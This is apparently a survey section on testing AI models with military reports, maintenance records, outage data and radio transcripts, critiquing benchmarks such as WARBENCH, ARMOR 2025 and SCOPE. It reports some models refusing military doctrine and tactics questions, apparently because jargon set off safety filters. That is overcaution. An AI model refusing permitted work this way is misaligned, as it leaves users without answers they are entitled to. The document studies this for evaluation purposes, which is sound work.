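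All four models passed. On a scale up to 4.33, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98, an A, while ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, a B+. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). This p-value overstates the certainty, because each examiner gave three grades for the same performance, and these tend to rise and fall together. The examiners also knew they were grading AI systems.

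The examination exposed some errors in vocabulary. ChatGPT described the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a current process for acquiring equipment, although it is outdated. Gemini called the joint forces' concept "multidomain operations", but its name is the Joint Warfighting Concept. A test built from old manuals could mark such answers as correct. Testers should therefore date every reference answer. They should also date the messages in the test, because the model has to interpret a report from 2019 using the terms of 2019.

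The examiners spoke in full sentences about strategy, so a high grade shows that a model can discuss strategy in the language of senior officers. That is a very different skill from reading a sergeant's message about two stopped vehicles.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on legal and doctrinal compliance rather than language, using 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics rules. GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average accuracy, 95.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B (both 2024) refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because military jargon such as "engage" and "hostile intent" set off their safety filters.

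Newer models also refuse some requests. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for tactical decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%. (The paper dates all its runs to January and February 2026, but GPT-5.4 came out in March, so either the dates or the model name must be wrong.) Models are more likely to refuse to plan an attack than to summarise a report, but a test of summaries should still count refusals. It should record them separately from abstentions, because a model can refuse even when the input contains everything needed for an answer.

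### Turning a doctrine question into a field report

*WARBENCH* also comes closest to a public paired test for military inputs. Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios again after removing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, or replacing facts with contradictory reports. They call the effect of this lost information catastrophic. But removing most of a scenario can remove the facts that determine the best decision, and then even an expert would do worse. The remaining sentences were also ordinary prose, so the results are little evidence of how models handle shorthand. *SeaAlert* (2026), a civilian test, is a better template for testing terse reports. It compares how well programs extract details such as a ship's name and position from clean and noisy versions of maritime distress messages.

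A tester can build a similar test from doctrine questions. The following invented example uses the Army's meaning of "fix".

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Doctrine question | In US Army tactics, what does it mean to fix an enemy force? |
| Clean report | Second Platoon has fixed the enemy at the bridge since 07:40 UTC. First Platoon is moving north. |
| Shorthand | 2 PLT FIXED EN AT BRIDGE SINCE 0740Z. 1 PLT MOV N. |
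| Shorthand with typos | 2 PLT FIXD EN AT BRDGE SICNE 0740Z. 1 PLT MVO N. |

After each of the three reports, the tester asks what Second Platoon is doing. The reference answer is "stopping the enemy from leaving the bridge". A model that answers "repairing the bridge" has used the everyday meaning, and one that answers "it has located the enemy" has used the targeting meaning. The second mistake is more dangerous because it sounds reasonable, and a commander who believes it may think the enemy is still free to move.

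Comparing a model's results on the four versions helps to show why it fails. If it can define "fix" but misreads the clean report, the problem is in applying the definition. If it fails only on the third version, the shorthand is the likely cause. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, typos rarely changed GPT-5.4's answers, so with current models the fourth version may add few errors to the third. But that experiment used ordinary prose, which gives a model more context than a line of capitals does.

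The set also needs a report with a different correct answer. "EN FIXED 2 PLT AT BRIDGE SINCE 0740Z" contains the same words as the shorthand version, but now the platoon can't leave. A model that recognises "fixed", "enemy" and "platoon" but guesses that the platoon fixed the enemy will get this wrong.

Soldiers who have recently written military reports should write the shorthand, because a programmer may invent abbreviations that no unit uses. Another soldier should check that the shorthand keeps the original meaning. The test also needs many different terms, because four hundred reports about fixing an enemy would mostly show whether the model knows the military meaning of "fix".

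### Messages that outsiders cannot see

No public study appears to have measured how accurately a current language model reads real military messages or messages from an exercise. The nearest evidence is a remark by Ruiz and Sell about Project Convergence, a large Army experiment. In October 2022, their centre used T0, a small open model from 2021, to summarise documents on classified networks and sort them by topic and sentiment. They report, without giving figures, that the model did well in many cases but faltered on text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

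Secrecy explains much of this gap. Real messages can reveal where units are, what their equipment can do and how they operate. Even a list of a model's mistakes could help an enemy by showing which wording misleads the model. Messages from exercises describe invented enemies but often real equipment, and the Project Convergence documents were on classified networks too. Unclassified doctrine is free to download, which is probably the main reason so many public tests use it.

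Armed forces may well have run good tests on real messages without publishing the results. Outsiders have only the doctrine scores, which can't substitute for results on real messages. Secrecy also makes a test harder to run, because the experts who write the reference answers need security clearance and any model that acts as judge has to run on the same secure network as the messages.

There also seems to be no public test on military reports in several languages or in dialect, although forces often work with local partners and interpreters. The nearest civilian field is mine clearance. *TextMineX* (2025) tested the extraction of facts from demining reports with 100 examples, all in English, and notes that such reports are often in Arabic, French or Ukrainian. Informal Arabic would be particularly useful to include in a test because people often type it in Latin letters and use digits for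 sounds that English lacks. A program that looks for numbers could easily misread "3askar", which means "soldiers", as three soldiers.

Language models have been tested for military medicine in a large public exercise, but no measurement of their accuracy in this field has been published. The Pentagon's AI office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts to look for faults in three models. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the participants tested two uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, which the office announced on 2 January 2025 (MeriTalk, *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*). DefenseScoop (2025) quotes a spokesperson who describes the exercise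 as a way to bring a wide range of perspectives into AI testing.

Turning the figure of 800 into an error rate would require the number of attempts and a way to remove duplicates. Even then, the rate would be higher than in ordinary use, because people who are looking for faults find more of them. The exercise is better suited to discovering kinds of failure, which a tester can then measure on a random sample of notes. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the Pentagon plans to build repeatable test sets from the results.

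Those sets would be most useful if they included notes as military clinicians write them, with medical and military shorthand side by side. For example, a note might read "Pt hurt L knee at PT, refer PT", meaning that the patient hurt the left knee during physical training and needs physical therapy.

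## Testing on maintenance and outage records

A maintenance work order is a request for a job on a piece of equipment and, later, a record of what the technician did. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) lists the usual fields: the equipment's number and location, a description of the work, its type (such as emergency or preventive), its priority, the dates, the hours of labour and the current status. Most are numbers or menu choices, but the description is free text, which an operator or technician usually types.

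These descriptions are terse because the writers address colleagues who know the equipment. The software may also limit their length, as in the rice mill records used in *Plant Memory*, where the limit was 40 characters. The fields that would explain a failure, such as its cause, are usually empty.

A technician reads the work order to decide which parts to bring and which repair to try. Later, someone may give it a failure code, a label from a fixed list, such as "leaking" or "overheating". Engineers count these codes to decide how often to service a machine, which spares to stock and when to replace it. If 50 pumps have 20 seal failures in four years, a seal lasts ten years on average. If half of the work orders for those failures carry the wrong code, the average will appear to be twenty years.

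Human labelling is not very reliable either. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which two expert organisations labelled the same wind turbine records. The resulting failure rates differed by more than 300% for some turbine parts.

### From a note to a failure code

*Plant Memory* quotes the description "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" and, separately, the remark "grease nahi tha, brg jam". If both belonged to one order, its rule-based program would process them roughly like this:

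1. **Standard wording.** A table of local abbreviations turns "parb" into "parboiling" and "brg" into "bearing", so the description becomes "parboiling dryer elevator bearing change".
2. **Equipment.** The program looks for "dryer elevator" in the plant's list of machines. The word "parboiling" helps to rule out elevators in other areas.
3. **Component and action.** Someone replaced a bearing. The program's confidence in the component is 0.75, or 0.92 if the order also shows that the store issued a bearing.
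4. **Failure code.** The description doesn't mention what was wrong with the bearing. From the description alone, the program would fall back on a default for that component, such as bearing wear, and mark it as an inference with a confidence of 0.55. Wear has the code 2.4 in ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability data.
5. **Cause.** The remark, in a mixture of Hindi and English, means that there was no grease and the bearing jammed. That points to inadequate lubrication.

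The fourth step is the risky one, because the technician may have changed a healthy bearing on schedule. If the test gives the model only the description, the reference answer for the failure code should be "not stated". "Bearing wear" may often be correct, but the description does not establish it.

### Learning a list of codes

*Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification* (Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li, 2023) was probably the earliest test of a language model on this task. GPT-3.5 (2022) had to assign one of 22 failure mode codes, based on ISO 14224, to each short observation from a work order, such as "runs for a while and trip". An expert had labelled 502 observations for training and 62 for testing.

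Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.46, which here is roughly the share of correct codes. After fine-tuning it scored 0.81, while a much smaller program trained on the same examples scored 0.60. The test had only 62 cases, so the 0.81 score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and seven of the codes appeared just once.

Most of the improvement, about 16 of the 22 or so extra correct answers, came from a single code. The experts had labelled 17 of the 62 observations "minor in-service problems". Judging by the scores, GPT-3.5 got about one of these right before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. The model may have understood the observations but not known what the experts used this vague label for. A tester should therefore define each code for the model before concluding that it can't read the entries.

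A newer model has done well on similar tasks, though on different records. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Youn and others that used GPT-4o mini (2024) on service reports for radiotherapy machines. Two specialists independently labelled 48 reports, and the model's accuracy was 90% in identifying the action and 95% in identifying the affected subsystem. The study did not fully define its measure of accuracy.

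Simple rules can still be more accurate than a language model. On the 400 synthetic work orders in *Plant Memory*, the rules identified the right component 96.2% of the time and the right failure code 88.9% of the time. The language model gpt-oss-120b (2025) was less accurate on every field. The same developer wrote the rules and the program that generated the orders, so the rules were unusually likely to recognise the abbreviations. *Plant Memory* describes its results as optimistic.

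### A large archive of wind turbine records

In a 2026 study, Malyi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 (March 2026) on 16,316 real maintenance records from 280 turbines. For each record, the model proposed the affected system, the type of maintenance, the action and the failure mode. One record described replacing worn brake pads, but someone had filed it under "Hydraulic Systems" and left the action blank. The model moved it to the drive train brake and filled in the action as "Replace brake pads".

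Malyi then checked the final labels for 800 records against the full text. The random sample closely matched the archive's mix of outcomes. The table shows the share of labels he approved. The last column covers fields that the system left unresolved.

| Field | All records | Specific label | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Maintenance type | 87.3% | 90.4% | 81.2% |
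| Action | 85.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Failure mode | 77.5% | 87.7% | 46.7% |

He approved all four fields in 58.8% of records. Counts of work by system are therefore safer to plan from than counts of failure modes.

The figures for systems and maintenance types partly reflect a lenient standard, because Malyi approved an unchanged label unless the text clearly contradicted it. He approved 99.2% of the maintenance types the model left unchanged. When the model changed the type, he required evidence for the new one and approved only 64.9%. If that share holds for the whole archive, about 1,240 of the 3,541 changes lack support, although the original labels may also have been wrong.

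The system also abstained too often. More than half of the failure modes it left unresolved were mistakes, because the text either supported an answer or described work that involved no failure. The surrounding software caused some of these mistakes by discarding every answer that the model did not rate as highly confident and by skipping the failure mode if the action was unresolved. The model also made the opposite mistake. One record mentioned an alarm that improved after a generator bearing was replaced, and the model specified rolling-contact fatigue, which nobody had recorded.

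Only one person checked the labels, and he had helped to build the system. Having a second engineer label the same records without seeing the model's answers would show how many of the rejections are matters of opinion. The software also standardised common abbreviations before passing the text to the model, so the study does not show how well GPT-5.4 interprets raw shorthand.

Labelling the archive with the model cost $369 and took under seven hours. In their 2025 benchmark, Malyi and colleagues cite an estimate that a specialist may need two working weeks for one wind farm, and this archive covers 31 farms. Even with a good deal of checking, the model could save a lot of work.

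### Predicting the repair

Choosing a repair is harder than labelling one that someone has already made. In 2025, Kumar, Farahat and Gupta at Hitachi gave seven models descriptions of aircraft problems and asked them to write the maintenance action (*Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*). The log entries come from the University of North Dakota's aviation programme and are part of MaintNet, a public collection of maintenance records.

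The researchers ran each model on the raw entries and on a copy in which they had used a 65-term dictionary to expand abbreviations, such as "cyl" to "cylinder" and "batt" to "battery". They tested both versions with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (few-shot).

The table gives two of their five scores, each for raw text and then for expanded text. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the recorded action. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two sentences, so a reworded answer can still score well.

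| Model | ROUGE-1, no examples | Cosine, no examples | ROUGE-1, five examples | Cosine, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.323 → 0.330 | 0.587 → 0.591 | 0.353 → 0.356 | 0.595 → 0.600 |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 0.353 → 0.358 | 0.562 → 0.567 | 0.339 → 0.343 | 0.578 → 0.581 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | 0.316 → 0.319 | 0.535 → 0.538 | 0.322 → 0.326 | 0.558 → 0.564 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B (2024) | 0.319 → 0.325 | 0.532 → 0.538 | 0.294 → 0.297 | 0.547 → 0.551 |
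| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 0.290 → 0.302 | 0.518 → 0.526 | 0.345 → 0.345 | 0.571 → 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 0.286 → 0.292 | 0.524 → 0.527 | 0.274 → 0.275 | 0.526 → 0.526 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (2024) | 0.247 → 0.254 | 0.515 → 0.521 | 0.328 → 0.327 | 0.571 → 0.572 |

Expanding the abbreviations made little difference, raising no score in the table by more than 0.012. Giving the models five examples raised GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 score on raw text by 0.031 and Phi-3.5-mini's by 0.081, although three of the small models did slightly worse with them.

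This is only weak evidence that abbreviations are harmless. The dictionary is short, and abbreviations like "cyl" and "batt" are easy to guess. The averages also include entries that the dictionary may not have changed. If the researchers expanded the recorded actions as well, some of the small gain may come from "cylinder" now appearing in both the models' answers and the reference. A more direct test would use only entries with a difficult abbreviation and ask the model what the abbreviation means.

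#### What the scores leave out

The scores are also a poor measure of whether a repair was right. In one of the examples from the prompt, cylinder 4 has no compression because of a leaking valve, and the recorded action is to install a new cylinder and piston. A model that suggested replacing the valve would score poorly, although that might be a sensible repair. Naming the wrong cylinder would barely lower the score, as with the wrong pump number in the earlier example.

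Many problems have several possible repairs, and Kumar and colleagues excluded those with more than one recorded repair. This removed 736 of the 3,595 distinct problems, but 44% of the distinct pairs of problem and action. A single reference answer looks most reasonable for the remaining 2,859 problems, though perhaps only because many of them occurred just once. A tester could instead keep the recurring problems and ask mechanics to list every acceptable repair.

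#### Fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the small models on between 10% and 90% of the records and tested them on the rest. Training on 90% raised Gemma-3-4B's ROUGE-1 score from 0.357 to 0.405 and its cosine similarity from 0.561 to 0.616. Llama-3.2-3B's ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.321 to 0.366 and its cosine similarity from 0.536 to 0.574. Phi-4-mini improved less; its ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.303 to 0.333.

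Gemma already scored 0.395 on ROUGE-1 after training on 10% of the records. A few hundred examples can probably teach a model how mechanics phrase their entries, but not much about repairing aircraft. Gemma's cosine similarity kept rising as the training data grew, so it may have learned some of the content too.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned Gemma beat GPT-4o. Gemma's lead in word overlap is fairly reliable, but its lead in cosine similarity (0.616 against 0.600) could easily be due to chance, because its score comes from only about 286 records and varies widely between them. GPT-4o also had at most five examples of the mechanics' style, while Gemma trained on more than two thousand.

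### Converting power outage reports

American utilities report power outages in many different formats. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Outage Data Initiative Nationwide (ODIN) asks them to use a standard one. *POTracker* (Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues, June 2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) that the team fine-tuned to convert outage reports to the standard format. They used 1,000 reports and kept 100 for testing.

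The standard format puts each value, such as the number of customers without power, between tags that identify it. The researchers scored the text and the sequence of tags separately, each by its similarity to a reference report.

| Method | Text | Tags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no fine-tuning | 28.9% | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Four other fine-tuning methods | 28.3–28.9% | 3.4–3.5% | 15.9–16.2% |
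| Hand-written conversion rules | 43.9% | 79.0% | 61.5% |
| POTracker | 51.8% | 86.5% | 69.1% |

The 86.5% that Phan and colleagues call "structural accuracy" is not the share of reports that were valid. A report could score 99% and still lack a tag that another program needs to read it. It would be more useful to know how many reports pass an automatic check against the standard, and how many have the right place, start time and number of customers.

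The comparison with the other language models is doubtful. The model without fine-tuning had to produce the format from the name of the standard, without an example, so its low score for tags is unsurprising. It is much stranger that four kinds of fine-tuning made no difference, since hundreds of examples would normally teach a model at least which tags to use. Those runs may have failed for a technical reason.

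POTracker's distinguishing feature is a penalty during training when the finished report differs from the reference. As the paper describes it, this penalty should have no effect. Training works out which tiny changes to the model's internal values would reduce the error, but a tiny change usually leaves the finished text exactly the same, so the penalty can't guide those changes. POTracker's advantage over the other fine-tuned models therefore probably has another cause.

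The most informative comparison is with the hand-written rules, which two data scientists wrote after reading 100 reports. POTracker beat these rules by less than eight points.

### When another model writes the reference answers

GPT-5.2 (2025) wrote the reference reports for POTracker, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-5.2. Suppose an outage report gives the start time as 06:40 without a time zone, and GPT-5.2 wrongly records it as 06:40 UTC. The scoring then favors a model that makes the same mistake over one that leaves the zone blank. POTracker also learned from GPT-5.2's reports, so it is especially likely to repeat such mistakes.

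Errors in the reference can create large uncertainty about a model's true accuracy. Suppose a model agrees with the reference on 86% of fields, and the reference is wrong on 10%. The model's true accuracy is 76% if it repeats all of the reference's errors, and 96% if it gets all of those fields right.

Phan and colleagues asked two experts to rate a sample of the reference reports (the paper gives the sample size as 50 in one place and 100 in another). The ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 with a median of 5, so at least half were perfect and the rest averaged about 3 or less. The ratings also don't show which fields are wrong. For a test of 100 reports, experts could correct every reference by hand.

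The 2025 wind turbine benchmark shows how much the choice of reference labels can matter. Malyi and colleagues had 11 models classify more than 400 maintenance logs. They used GPT-5's labels as the reference, and also measured how often each model agreed with the most common answer among all 11.

| Model | F1 against GPT-5 | Agreement with most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
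| o3 (2025) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The model o3 is well ahead of Gemma 3 12B, a small model that ran on a laptop, when both are compared with GPT-5, but the two are level when compared with the most common answer. GPT-5 agreed with the other models less often than any model except Mistral 7B did. It may have classified the logs more accurately than the others, or applied the categories in an unusual way. Determining which would require labels from people who know the turbines.

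The logs were also easier than usual because the researchers kept only the most informative ones. They gave the small models an English translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the commercial models the original Portuguese.

### Archived records and live use

All these scores come from stored or synthetic records. Phan and colleagues say POTracker is part of the chatbot on ODIN's live outage map, but they tested it on reports from 2024 and 2025.

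A stored work order often contains information that nobody had when the fault occurred. Malyi and colleagues (2026) combined each original description with all the notes that technicians added later, which can include the diagnosis and the parts replaced. That is the right input for labelling an archive, but a model helping a technician on the way to a stopped turbine may have only a description such as "stops with the error". To test that use, the tester should remove everything added to each record after the point when someone would have asked the model for help.

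Results also depend on which industry the records come from. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one set of aviation records helped with another, while training on car records often made results on aviation records worse. That work used older and smaller models, but a railway, nuclear plant or water company should still not assume that a model that scores well on aircraft or wind turbine records will do well on its own logs.

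## Testing on radio speech

Control room staff, pilots and patrol officers exchange much of their information by voice radio, which is usually harder to transcribe than a consultation recorded on a phone. A radio channel carries only some of the frequencies in a voice. The simulations in *RADE* (2025) imitate ordinary long-distance radio by keeping only the frequencies between 300 and 2,700 hertz, and much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that range. If people start talking before the transmitter is ready, listeners miss their first words. When two people transmit at once on the same frequency, they can drown each other out.

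In the same simulations, one digital system broke down abruptly when the signal fell below a certain strength, while analogue speech got worse gradually. A test at a single signal strength could easily miss the strength at which the digital system fails.

Air traffic controllers and pilots make up for some of this by using standard phrases, saying most numbers digit by digit and saying letters as words such as "echo" and "mike", which narrows what a listener can expect to hear. But they often talk fast and depart from the standard phrases, and they speak with many different accents. Most calls last only a few seconds, so there is little context for correcting a misheard word.

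### From audio to command

A call-sign is the name that identifies an aircraft or other station on the radio. In a transcript from *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a tower tells a small aircraft, "Cirrus 485 echo mike reid hill view tower, enter right traffic runway 31 right". The pilot reads back, "Enter right traffic runway 31 right, 5 echo mike".

A transcription program first has to turn the sound into these words. A language model then has to extract the command that aircraft N485EM should join the circuit around the airport, make right-hand turns and use runway 31 right. It also has to match "Cirrus 485 echo mike" and "5 echo mike" to the same aircraft.

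The transcript has "reid hill view" instead of "Reid Hillview", which does no harm. If the program dropped the final "right", the transcript given to the model would no longer show which of two parallel runways the controller meant, so a consequence-weighted score would penalise that error far more.

### Accents and local vocabulary

*Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests transcription of Southeast Asian speech. The researchers, from Singapore's air force, fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper on 37 hours of recordings from an internal archive. They compared their model with versions that others had fine-tuned on ATCO2, a collection of real traffic from several international airports. The table gives word error rates on three test sets, including ATCOSIM, which contains simulated traffic with German, Swiss and French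 accents.

| Model | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 (2023), unmodified | 79.0% | 80.4% | 93.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3, fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 37.6% | 46.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper Small (2022), unmodified | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |
| Whisper Small, fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 42.5% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Whisper Small, fine-tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |

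(A rate can exceed 100% because a program can insert words that nobody said.)

The unmodified large model made 13 to 14 more errors per 100 words on the Southeast Asian speech than on the other two sets. The recordings also differ in vocabulary and noise, and the style of the transcripts may matter too, so this gap does not measure the effect of accent alone. ATCOSIM has clean audio, and Wee and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Whisper with an error rate of 1.19% on it, so a rate of 80% is surprisingly high. Formatting may explain part of it, because a simple comparison counts five errors if Whisper writes "FL350" and the reference has "flight level three five zero".

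Fine-tuning on local speech reduced the small model's error rate from 122.6% to 9.8%, but that gain also combines the effects of accent, place names, noise and transcript style. Some of it may come from familiar voices, since the paper doesn't rule out that the same controllers appear in both the training and test recordings. On ATCO2, the locally trained model did much better than the unmodified one but worse than the one trained on ATCO2. A force that operates in several regions would need to test each region separately.

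A tester could isolate the effect of accent by having people with different accents read the same instructions and passing all the recordings through the same radio channel. *RADE for Land Mobile Radio* (2025) instead isolates the effect of the channel by passing the same 500 recordings of read speech through two simulated radio systems at several signal strengths and comparing Whisper's error rates.

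### Recovering a call-sign

Controllers normally begin an instruction with the call-sign, so cutting off the start of a transmission is especially harmful. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (Blatt and Klakow, 2024) gives the examples "lufthansa one two four lima echo" and "ryanair three five four lima echo", which both become "four lima echo" when the first three words are lost.

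In December 2024, they described a program that uses aircraft positions to recover such call-signs. It consists of small models that are much older in design than current chatbots, and it works as follows:

1. It compares the transcript with the call-sign of each aircraft near the airport and scores the similarity.
2. It classifies the instruction, for example as a turn or a change of altitude, and checks which aircraft are where pilots usually receive such instructions.
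3. It combines the two scores and picks an aircraft.

Blatt and Klakow tested the program on about 100 transcripts from Prague, where about 30 aircraft were usually nearby. When they removed the first four words from the transcripts, the first step alone found the right aircraft less than half the time. With no transcript at all, the full program found the right aircraft in 16% to 37% of cases, depending on how noisy its training transcripts were, compared with about 3% for guessing.

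Even the best version chose the wrong aircraft almost two times out of three, though that is still impressive without a transcript. It can only use the aircraft's positions to estimate which one a controller is likely to be addressing. The estimate could give someone replaying the recording a useful shortlist, but it should not be logged as the answer.

*ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger collection, with 203 hours of speech selected from ATCO2 and a call-sign label for each of its 170,385 utterances. The evaluation part has 1,470 utterances with human transcripts, and 133 of its 366 call-signs never appear in the training part. A tester can therefore check whether a model recognises new call-signs, as it would have to when a new flight arrives.

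A version of Whisper-large-v3 that others had fine-tuned for air traffic had a word error rate of 14.9% on this part. Live traffic would probably be harder, because every evaluation clip had to contain a full call-sign, which excludes replies that end in a shortened one such as "5 echo mike". The training part is also unusually clean, because the filters for signal quality, length and a recognisable call-sign kept only 2% to 7% of each month's audio.

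Li and colleagues also trained a model to judge whether a call-sign matches a recording. It was right 88.5% of the time when half of the pairs matched. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 14% of the mismatched call-signs. With 29 other aircraft nearby, that rate would produce about four false matches per recording, so a working system would have to rank the candidates rather than judge each one separately.

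The collection also includes descriptions written by a language model, but these preserved the numbers only about half the time, so they would make poor reference answers.

### Whether transcription errors change the meaning

At an airport without a control tower, pilots announce their positions and plans on a shared frequency. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software could interpret 250 such calls from one American airport. OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe (2025) transcribed each call. Google's Gemma 3 27B (2025) then identified the aircraft and chose the pilot's intention, such as landing on a particular runway, from a fixed list.

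The researchers ran the models with and without background information, which included local terms, runway numbers, 50 labelled examples and a list of nearby aircraft with their types and positions. The list helps because pilots may call the same aircraft "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk".

| | Word error rate | Right aircraft | Right intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background information | 34.0% | 94.8% | 82.8% |
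| Without it | 60.6% | 63.6% | 32.8% |

Sangeetha and colleagues conclude from the first row that transcription errors do not greatly affect a language model's ability to extract the meaning. Many errors were harmless because the list has only about 16 intentions, so a call can contain the wrong distance and still clearly announce a landing on runway 8. The same error could be serious in a program that has to keep aircraft apart.

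The study doesn't show how much the transcription errors reduced Gemma's accuracy, though. Gemma got the intention wrong in 43 of the 250 calls, but the researchers did not run it on the human transcripts for comparison. The errors lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points if it would have scored 85% on those transcripts, or by about 15 if it would have scored 98%. The second row doesn't show which is closer, because removing the background information also removed the examples that taught Gemma how to apply the labels.

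The imperfect labels were still useful. When the researchers shuffled them among aircraft, a program that predicted each aircraft's position two minutes ahead became 0.16 km less accurate.

### Monitoring readbacks

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from May 2026 that compares a pilot's readback with the controller's instruction. In one example, the controller says "turn right heading 330" and the pilot replies "Turn right 30". The program labels each reply as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a readback. A small classifier proposes a label, and then Qwen3-14B (2025), which the researchers did not fine-tune, reviews it using up to four similar examples of each kind.

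The full program labelled 91.1% of 1,140 test pairs correctly, compared with 87.0% for the classifier alone. Qwen3 helped most with incorrect readbacks, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%.

Without the classifier or any examples, Qwen3 had an accuracy of 48.0% across five labels. It apparently labeled every readback as correct, since exactly 48.0% of the readbacks in the test were correct and its F1 score is also what a program would get by doing this. The monitor would have missed every error, although its accuracy might suggest a weak but working system.

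The main result provides little evidence of how well the program handles radio speech, because it received text that trained controllers had transcribed from Chinese traffic. Deng and colleagues also made the faulty readbacks by altering real, correct ones, so the test can't show how often such errors occur or whether real errors are harder to spot.

In one example, the flight number 7566 appears in a readback as "75", and Deng and colleagues think transcription software probably cut it short. If so, the pilot made no mistake, but the reference answer is still "incorrect". A monitor that uses only transcripts can't distinguish a pilot's error from a transcription error.

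Deng and colleagues also report that the program corrected 96.6% of faulty readbacks. It does this by copying the controller's instruction and moving the call-sign to the end, so it would repeat any wrong heading in the transcript of the instruction. The correction results also list 284 incorrect readbacks, but the test set has only 268. Deng and colleagues may have grouped the readbacks by the program's label instead of the true one, in which case the 96.6% would reflect false alarms more than missed errors.

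Speed also matters, because an alarm is most useful before the aircraft starts to turn or climb. A faster version with Qwen3-4B took 3.2 seconds per exchange and was 88.1% accurate. A live system would also need time for transcription.

### When outside data help and when they mislead

Radar data and flight plans can supply some of the information lost from the audio. If the transcript has only "four lima echo" and radar shows only one nearby aircraft whose call-sign ends that way, the identification is probably safe. But radar can't show which altitude the controller has just assigned. A flight plan may give an altitude, but controllers often assign a different one.

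Outside data can also hide the mistakes a monitor is supposed to catch. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to flight level 350 and the pilot reads back 250 over a noisy channel. Suppose also that the sound fits "250" ten times as well as "350", but 99% of readbacks repeat the instruction correctly. A program that combines these two figures would calculate odds of 99 to 10 in favour of 350 and transcribe "350" with about 91% confidence. This method would make most transcripts more accurate, but it would erase the pilot's error. A readback monitor should therefore transcribe the pilot's words without using the instruction, and only then compare the two.

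An incomplete list of aircraft causes a similar problem. If the calling aircraft is missing from the list because it has no working transponder, a model that has to choose from the list will pick the wrong one. A tester can run the same calls with the correct list, with the calling aircraft removed, and with another aircraft added that has a similar call-sign. When the calling aircraft is missing, the model should abstain.

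### Police, emergency and military radio

The best public test on emergency service radio uses police transmissions from Chicago. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 62,080 transmissions, about 46 hours of audio, which the team shares with researchers on request. They sampled 11 dispatch zones by day and night, and kept two zones out of the training data.

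Unmodified Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 50.8%. A fine-tuned model from another family, NeMo, had a rate of 27.3%, and 30% to 31% in the two zones left out of its training data. It could therefore handle unfamiliar parts of the same city, but it might do worse with another police force, which has its own street names and codes.

People also found these recordings difficult. Professional transcribers differed from other transcribers on a median of 26% of words, and about 13% of transmissions contained a part that a transcriber marked as unintelligible. When listeners disagree this much, even a perfect model would appear to make many errors when scored against one person's transcript. Srivastava and colleagues say the fine-tuned models approached human performance, but note that the people heard long stretches of audio, while the models were given only single transmissions. The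 study tested only transcription, so it doesn't show whether a language model could extract the right address or suspect description.

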